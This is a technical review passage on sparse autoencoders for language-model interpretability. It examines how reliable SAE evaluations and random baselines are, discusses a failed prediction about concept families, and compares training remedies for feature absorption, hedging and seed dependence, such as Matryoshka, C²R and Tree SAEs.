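Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable test in the audit. This strengthens the argument that most SAEs have too low an L0, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso based it partly on *k*-sparse probes on more than 100 datasets. But probing can miss errors in the decoder. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder in the audit so that each latent added some other latent's direction, scores for probing and automated interpretability hardly changed, because both depend only on when latents fire.

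Probing detects only half of the distortion in absorption. It can show that a "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short", but not that the decoder of the "short" latent also contains the "starts with S" direction. Hedging changes decoders too, and if a latent still fires on the same inputs, probing cannot detect the change.

RAVEL, another test in SAEBench, does depend on the decoder. It measures how well one fact that a model associates with something, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language spoken there. The part of its score that measures this separation had very little noise and fell from 0.70 to 0.29 when Chanin shuffled the decoder. But he could not check it against known features because it requires a real language model.

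SAEs of similar design are harder to tell apart. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including SCR and TPP at some settings, a different variant scored best with each training seed. The failed attempt to remove hedging with snap loss is therefore even harder to interpret, since SAEBench scores might not have shown a modest improvement.

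The audit leaves out the absorption score on the grounds that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than overall quality. The audit therefore does not measure the score's noise between runs or its accuracy on known features. This gap affects rankings of SAE types by absorption, but not the evidence that absorption exists, since removing the "short" latent's component along the letter probe showed the effect directly. The audit is also not fully independent of the findings discussed here, because it shares an author, Chanin, with the absorption and hedging papers, SAEBench and SynthSAEBench.

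Averaging a score over latents can also hide poor quality in the latents an SAE uses most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that most scores weight every latent equally, although some are used far more than others. In the SAEs they examined, the ten latents that fired most often, out of thousands, typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. The latents that contributed most also tended to be less interpretable and more redundant.

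Weighting all latents equally has the opposite effect on measures of seed dependence. The latents that fire most often are the most likely to reappear with a different seed, so unstable latents make up a larger share of a dictionary's latents than of its activity.

### Random baselines

An SAE's score is hard to interpret without a baseline from an SAE that has learned almost nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Automated scoring rated the latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. A latent can therefore be interpretable without reflecting anything the language model learned. Stability across seeds was a better test in GPT-2, where most stable latents disappeared when the model's weights were random.

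*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a trained language model but keeps part of the SAE at or near its random starting values. One baseline freezes the decoder, another freezes the encoder, and a "soft-frozen" version trains the decoder but keeps each direction's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above. The main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents.

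The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to normally trained ones. For BatchTopK, their automated interpretability score was 0.88 versus 0.90. For JumpReLU at an L0 of 160, their explained variance was 0.79 versus 0.85. Across the main comparisons, their probing accuracy was 0.69 versus 0.72, and their RAVEL score was 0.73 versus 0.72.

The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests, so this result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37°. By a rough calculation, with so many latents in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, some latent could reach a similarity of about 0.67 with any given feature, just below the usual threshold for calling two latents the same. The encoder also trains freely, and Chanin's test with a shuffled decoder shows that probing and automated interpretability measure only the encoder.

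The baseline with a fixed encoder is a better test of the probing and interpretability scores. Its probing accuracy at an L0 of 225 was 0.65, against 0.70 for a normal BatchTopK SAE and 0.50 for guessing. About 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. So training improves the encoder, but an SAE can get much of a typical score without learning when each latent should fire. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a judgment of SAEs.

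The baselines also suggest a reason for seed dependence. The researchers noticed that reconstruction error stops improving early in training, while decoder directions are still close to their initial values. They suspect that an SAE can reduce its loss by making small adjustments to a large random dictionary, without finding new directions. If so, runs with different starting weights would end with different latents, and SAEs that share a seed would look more alike than they should, as may have happened with Gemma Scope. This explanation cannot hold for every latent, because some SAEs with different seeds reach an average decoder similarity of about 0.8. It is more plausible for rare latents, which training adjusts less often.

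### A failed prediction about families of concepts

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict where absorption should occur. They use the term in their own sense, to mean that one direction for a family such as "fruit" replaces the separate latents for its members. Their threshold, $\lambda_c=\alpha^2k/(k-1)$, is the sparsity weight above which a single family latent gives a lower loss than *k* separate ones. With four children and $\alpha=0.5$, the loss is $4\lambda$ for separate latents and $\lambda+1$ for the family latent, so the threshold is ⅓. When they calculated both losses directly on synthetic data that met the assumptions, the switch to the family latent came within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings.

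The researchers then registered a test on Pythia-160M before running it. They took 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and estimated a threshold for each. To measure absorption, they recorded the most active latent for each example and calculated the share of the family's examples that had the most common one. Families with lower thresholds should have had more absorption, so they predicted a correlation of −0.6 or below between threshold and absorption. The observed correlation was +0.41, significant in the direction opposite to the prediction.

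A flaw in the test can explain much of this. The number of children "present" in a real activation was unknown, so the researchers used the size of the whole family. Even if every child has its own latent and there is no absorption, the most common winner comes first a quarter of the time in a family of four, but only a tenth of the time in a family of ten. Small families therefore appear to have more absorption. They also have higher estimated thresholds, because $k/(k-1)$ is 1.33 for four children and 1.11 for ten, and the two effects together create a positive correlation. The correlation almost vanished once the researchers corrected for this baseline, so the flaw accounts for the wrong sign, but the corrected result doesn't support the prediction.

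They then developed a measure that compares how closely the decoder directions match the family direction and the children's directions. They chose its details on the original families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. The correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce them. This is better evidence than the failed test, although the measure uses a different definition of the family direction at each layer. The estimated thresholds and the new measure also depend on the same model's activations. Repeating the analysis with random decoder directions would show how much of the correlation comes from the SAE.

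Neither outcome changes the evidence for absorption as Chanin and colleagues defined it. Zhang and colleagues say that their theorem does not predict latents that skip part of a concept. When they added directions to the model's activations, the family and child directions affected its predictions equally, so this test did not show that a family direction had replaced its children.

Their hedging score, one minus the absolute cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder, is more sensitive to absorption than to hedging as originally defined. A fully absorbed latent from the four-feature model would score about 0.29, and a latent with the same mixture in its encoder and decoder would score 0. The reported values are also inconsistent, because a median similarity of 0.94 should correspond to a median score of about 0.06, not the published 0.014.

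## Training changes that reduce these effects, and what they cost

A change to SAE training can test an explanation of these effects as well as improve the SAE. If the pressure for sparsity causes absorption, a loss that opposes this pressure should reduce absorption, and stronger opposition should reduce it more. Most remedies so far target absorption, and a few target seed dependence. The main remedy for hedging modifies one of the absorption remedies.

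### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries. The smallest consists of the first few latents, and each larger one adds more latents to those before it. In the loss that Bussmann and colleagues introduced in March 2025, every dictionary has to reconstruct the activation by itself:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\lVert x-b_{dec}-\sum_{i\le m}f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux}.$$

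Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of dictionary sizes, and the auxiliary term keeps latents from going permanently silent.

Common features tend to be in the small dictionaries, because representing them reduces the error on many inputs. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S", and only a larger one has a latent for "short". The activation on "short" is $p+c$, as before. If the general latent fires, the smallest dictionary reconstructs $p$ and has a squared error of 1. If it does not fire, the error is 2, and the "short" latent cannot reduce it because it is outside this dictionary. Absorption still means one fewer active latent in the full dictionary, but it now increases the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error, which is also part of the loss.

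The protection works only if parent and child enter at different levels. If they enter together, every dictionary contains both or neither, so training doesn't penalize absorption. The main SAE had levels of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, so more than half of its latents enter together at the last level. First letters are common features, so the standard test would probably not reveal absorption among these rarer latents. This might be why wide Matryoshka SAEs showed little first-letter absorption even though their latents became less sensitive.

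On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. Bussmann and colleagues also compared individual latents in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, a separate "Lily" latent appeared and the general one stopped firing on that name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its general latent still fired on the name.

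Changing the strength of the nested constraint gives a better test of the explanation than a single comparison.

- With three levels instead of five, absorption was worse and the language model's predictions were better.
- With ten levels, absorption improved slightly, but predictions and automated interpretability became much worse.
- Giving each level a weight proportional to the number of latents it adds, which favours the full dictionary, also improved predictions and worsened absorption.

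Absorption therefore responded to the constraint in the direction that the explanation predicts.

The measured drawbacks of Matryoshka SAEs were modest. At an L0 of 40, explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0 values, the language model predicted text about as well with either type of SAE. But the benefit did not carry over to a model trained on chess games, where researchers know many of the features because they can read them off the board. On that model, Matryoshka SAEs matched other types at low L0 and did somewhat worse at high L0.

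The nested loss also reduced the structure that decoder directions share. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance of the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions, compared with 55% for the BatchTopK SAE's. This fits the suggestion that absorption produces some of the apparent composition of latents.

### Hedging in the small dictionaries

In the "short" example, the smallest dictionary still has an error of 1 when the general latent fires, because it has no latent for $c$. It can reduce the average error by tilting the general latent towards $c$, which is hedging. *Feature Hedging* therefore argues that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging, since their inner dictionaries are in effect narrow SAEs.

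Since hedging adds the child's direction to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, the right mixture of the two might cancel out. The balance Matryoshka SAE gives each level its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\beta_m\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert^2+\lambda S_m\Big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{aux},$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty, if the SAE has one. Setting every weight to 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. Setting all but the last to 0 gives a standard SAE.

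The toy test used four perpendicular features. The parent was present on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children was present on 15% of the inputs containing the parent. The SAE had four latents, and its single inner level contained only the parent's latent. When the inner level's loss had a weight of 0, absorption gave the parent's encoder negative components along the children. When only the inner level's error trained the parent's latent, hedging made these components positive. At a weight of 0.25, they almost vanished and the SAE was nearly perfect. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that a balanced loss preserves a good dictionary but doesn't test whether training with that loss would find one.

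The parent's decoder probably stays clean because of the full dictionary's error. If the parent's latent added part of a child on inputs where the child is absent, no other latent could subtract it, so the error would remain. Cancellation in the encoder does not explain the clean decoder by itself, because absorption does not subtract anything from the parent's decoder.

A single weight no longer cancels both effects when the children differ in frequency. In a second version, where the three children had probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, the best single weight was about 0.17. It left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging towards the most common one. This is probably because, under the earlier formula for hedging, a lone parent latent would take on 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5 of the three children's directions, whereas absorption pushes towards excluding each child completely, however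 rare it is. Each child therefore needs a different weight. The researchers suggest learning separate weights for individual latents but did not try it.

The experiments used BatchTopK SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller level's weight was the next larger level's weight times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0.75, for example, gives the smallest level a weight of $0.75^4$, or about 0.32. Each multiplier was tested with ten seeds. Multipliers around 0.75 did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), and absorption remained low.

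Unlike TPP, spurious correlation removal (SCR) favoured higher multipliers, which puzzled the researchers because they expected the two tests to measure the same thing. An audit has since found both tests unreliable, so the disagreement matters less, but TPP's results are also weaker evidence for balancing. The probing results are better evidence, and they include a new test on parts of speech. The researchers chose parts of speech because such general features have very many child features and should be most affected by absorption and hedging.

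The benefit may be smaller for other Matryoshka SAEs. The smallest level in this experiment had 128 latents, a size at which hedging is severe, while the smallest level in Bussmann and colleagues' main SAE had 2,048. The hedging degree before and after balancing was not reported, so it is an inference that the scores improved because hedging decreased.

### Penalising overlapping latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, trace absorption and splitting to a different feature of the loss. L1 and TopK judge each input separately, so nothing encourages an SAE to use the same latent for a feature on every input. Their remedy adds a penalty that looks at a whole batch. Let $z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations across the batch, and let $j(i)$ be the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of $i$. With $h$ latents, the penalty is

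$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\rho_i^2\,\Big(\lVert z_i\rVert+\lVert z_{j(i)}\rVert\Big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative.

The norms are supposed to reverse the preference for absorption, and an example from the four-feature toy model shows how far they succeed. In a batch of 100 inputs, the parent feature is present alone on 20 and with its child on 5. The table gives values for different degrees of absorption $\delta$, calculated with unit-length decoders.

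| $\delta$ | L1 penalty | Sum of the two batch norms | Sum of norms × $\rho^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 7.24 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 28.6 | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 7.63 | 3.82 |

The L1 penalty is lowest with full absorption. The sum of the norms is higher with full absorption than with none, as intended, but it is lowest with partial absorption. The correct dictionary has the lowest penalty only when this sum is multiplied by the squared similarity between the two decoder directions, which is zero for the correct dictionary because its directions are perpendicular.

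This follows from the condition that Jin and colleagues derive for their guarantee. Let $A$ be the parent's total squared activation on inputs where it appears alone, and $B$ the child's. The norms penalise further absorption only when

$$\delta\ge\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}.$$

Here $A/B$ is 4, so the threshold is one third. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers found that 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs met the condition. The median ratio was about 82, so the threshold is about 0.1. For a typical pair, the norms alone would still favour a little absorption.

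The penalty on overlap may therefore account for much of the improvement. OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalises similar decoder directions without using the norms, and it achieved most of the same improvement. The next table shows averages over five seeds for SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at *k* = 100. The prediction score is 1 if the reconstruction leaves the language model's output unchanged and 0 if it is no better than deleting the activations.

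| SAE | Absorption | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

The 95% confidence intervals for absorption in OrtSAE and C²R overlap, but the norms do have some effect of their own. When Jin and colleagues removed the similarity weighting, absorption was slightly lower in a single run (0.052 against 0.059). The prediction score also fell, from 0.963 to 0.844, so the two SAEs are hard to compare.

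In discussing the five-seed results, Jin and colleagues credit C²R with the lowest absorption, but the Matryoshka SAE had about half as much. The Matryoshka SAE also had less absorption in four of the five other comparisons, which changed the training data, the layer or the language model. C²R was ahead only on Qwen3-8B, at 0.002 against 0.003, where even BatchTopK scored only 0.007. C²R's real advantage is small. It reduced absorption without lowering the prediction score on Gemma's layer 12, where the Matryoshka SAE lost only about 0.002, and the two were equal on layer 20.

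C²R adds little compute to training because it searches for similar latents only within random groups of 8,192 and applies the penalty every fifth step. The penalty's strength needs tuning, though. Doubling the chosen value reduced absorption further but lowered the prediction score to 0.952. The method could also push apart features whose directions really are similar in the language model, as those of "December" and "Christmas" were in a network trained on word lists.

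### Building parents and children into the SAE

*Tree SAE* takes the most direct approach to absorption. It assigns latents to parents and lets a child's latent fire only if its parent's latent does:

$$f_i^*(x)=\begin{cases}f_i(x)&\text{if the parent's latent is active}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The SAE arranges its latents in a tree with two or four layers. If "short" is a child of "starts with S", the "short" latent can fire only when the "starts with S" latent does, so full absorption between them is impossible. Like a Matryoshka SAE, it requires each partial sum of layers to reconstruct the activation. The SAE learns the tree during training. Parents with a larger accumulated reconstruction loss receive more children, and child latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens move to a new parent.

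The gate only requires the parent's activation to exceed zero, so it cannot rule out partial absorption. *Tree SAE* also shows that a weakly active parent may be unrelated to its apparent child. In its example, one latent responds to time expressions such as "today" and "morning". Another, which fires on "Republican" and "Democrat", appears to be its child because the time latent is weakly active on those words too. The paper therefore also requires the parent's decoder to help reconstruct the child's concept, and this pair fails that requirement.

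The experiments used SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2, at L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs had similar amounts of absorption, much less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs had slightly more similar decoder directions than Matryoshka SAEs but reconstructed activations better. With only 6,000 latents, tree SAEs also had less absorption than Matryoshka SAEs. Because both designs use the nested loss, their similar results at 24,000 latents suggest that this loss prevents most first-letter absorption and that the gate adds little. A tree SAE should also hedge in its first layer, for the same reason that a Matryoshka SAE does.

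The main drawback is dead latents, because a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. In a test with four layers, reassignment reduced the share of dead latents in one layer from 8% to almost zero, but the paper still lists a high number of dead latents as a limitation.

A tree also allows only one parent per child. "Short" starts with S, but it is also an adjective and a word about size. If its latent belongs to the size parent, the gate does nothing to stop it from absorbing the first letter. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allow any number of parents, including none. Their method also repairs absorption directly by splitting a child's decoder into the parts that lie along its parents and a remainder,

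$$d_c=\sum_{p\in P_c}\delta_{cp}\,d_p+r_c,$$

and moving the parental parts back to the parents' latents. In the "short" example, the absorbed child has decoder $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ and activation √2. Moving the part along $p$ gives the parent's latent an activation of 1 and leaves the child's latent with direction $c$ and an activation of 1, which is the dictionary without absorption.

Shen and colleagues report that this step substantially reduces absorption. However, the method accepts a set of parents only if they are usually active when the child is. A fully absorbed parent is never active with its child, so it would fail this test. The method therefore seems suited only to partial absorption, unless other parts of the training first make the parent fire again.

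### Making separate runs agree

Reducing absorption does not necessarily make an SAE more reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested Matryoshka loss does not guarantee learning the same latents across runs or sparsity levels. In Song and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka SAEs were less consistent across seeds than BatchTopK SAEs.

Other methods restrict which dictionaries training can produce. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, require each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. This confines the directions to the same region for every seed, which makes the dictionaries more stable. The constraint can worsen reconstruction, because the best directions may lie outside that region, so a relaxed version allows small departures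 from it.

Ordered SAEs extend Matryoshka SAEs by putting all the latents in a strict order instead of a few groups, so latents can no longer be shuffled between runs. Measures such as PW-MCC already ignore shuffling, so a higher score would have to come from the nested training. A strict order also creates many very narrow inner dictionaries, where hedging should be worst.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tries a simpler constraint that is common elsewhere in machine learning. It adds a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

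$$\lambda_w\Big(\lVert W_{enc}\rVert^2+\lVert W_{dec}\rVert^2\Big).$$

The idea is that sparsity leaves many solutions open, and penalizing large weights might lead training to the same one each time. These SAEs fix every decoder direction at length one, so the penalty affects only the encoder.

Jedryszek and Crook tested this on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using TopK SAEs and three seeds. Among live latents, the share with matching encoders and decoders across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. The average similarity to the nearest decoder direction rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

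However, most latents died. At *k* = 40, 16,384 latents were alive without the penalty and 1,699 with it. The proportion of shared latents rose from 2% to 35%, but their number rose only from about 330 to about 600, so most of the change came from removing latents that did not match. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they did not train one to test whether the penalty does more than reduce the SAE's width.

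Agreement between the ordinary SAEs was also unusually low. Fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder similarity above 0.7, whereas Lim and colleagues found most latents stable on the same language model at *k* = 64. The set-ups differ, but the penalty might help less where agreement is already high.

The surviving latents seemed more useful for steering. A language model judged steering successful in 13.0% of trials with the penalised SAE and 6.3% with the unpenalised one. But the experiment excluded 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid explanation. Counting them as failures would lower the penalised SAE's success rate to 8.0%.

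### Agreement that comes from the method

A training change can make SAEs with different seeds agree even if they don't find the model's own features. For example, if every SAE had the same frozen random decoder, PW-MCC would be 1, but the decoder directions would contain no information about the language model. Gemma Scope's shared seed may have increased agreement between its SAEs in the same way, to a lesser degree.

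Some methods similarly build in agreement between SAEs. Mutual feature regularisation trains several SAEs at once and encourages them to learn similar latents. The distillation method in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* trains SAEs one after another. After each round, it selects the latents that contribute most to the language model's predictions and freezes their encoder directions for the next round. According to *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, 197 latents out of about 65,000 persisted across rounds. Their persistence is weaker evidence that they matter than their contribution to predictions, because each round inherits directions from the last. Repeating the whole process from other seeds would be a fairer test.

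Even without copying, a constraint can make every run choose the same wrong answer, just as a loss that favours absorption or hedging can. Take an archetypal SAE whose only training activations are 0, $p$ and $p+c$. No weighted average of them contains more of $c$ than of $p$. The child's correct direction, $c$, is then unavailable, while the absorbed direction, $p+c$, is allowed. (Subtracting the mean activation from the data first can remove this particular restriction.)

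Agreement between seeds is more informative when the training method does not impose it and when it disappears in a suitable control. For example, most stable latents disappeared when GPT-2's weights were random. Tests on synthetic data with hierarchies and correlations could also show whether a remedy that raises PW-MCC, the similarity between runs, raises GT-MCC, the similarity to the true features.

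### The remedies compared

The table lists the methods whose published comparisons are described above. The figures come from different language models and sparsity levels, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Remedy | Target | Gain | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Absorption | Score of 0.05 instead of 0.49 | 2 points of explained variance, about 50% more training time, more hedging | Bussmann and colleagues |
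| Balance Matryoshka | Hedging and absorption together | Better splitting and probing near a multiplier of 0.75 | Weights need tuning and cannot suit every latent | *Feature Hedging* |
| C²R | Absorption and splitting | Score of 0.066 instead of 0.191 | Penalty needs tuning and may separate features that are truly similar | Jin and colleagues |
| Tree SAE | Absorption | About the same as Matryoshka, with better reconstruction | More dead latents, one parent per child | *Tree SAE* |
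| Weight penalty | Seed dependence | About 35% of live latents shared instead of under 2% | About 90% of latents die | *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* |

The results in every row come from the researchers who proposed the method. The Matryoshka result has the best outside support, because Jin and colleagues found a similar reduction while testing a rival method.
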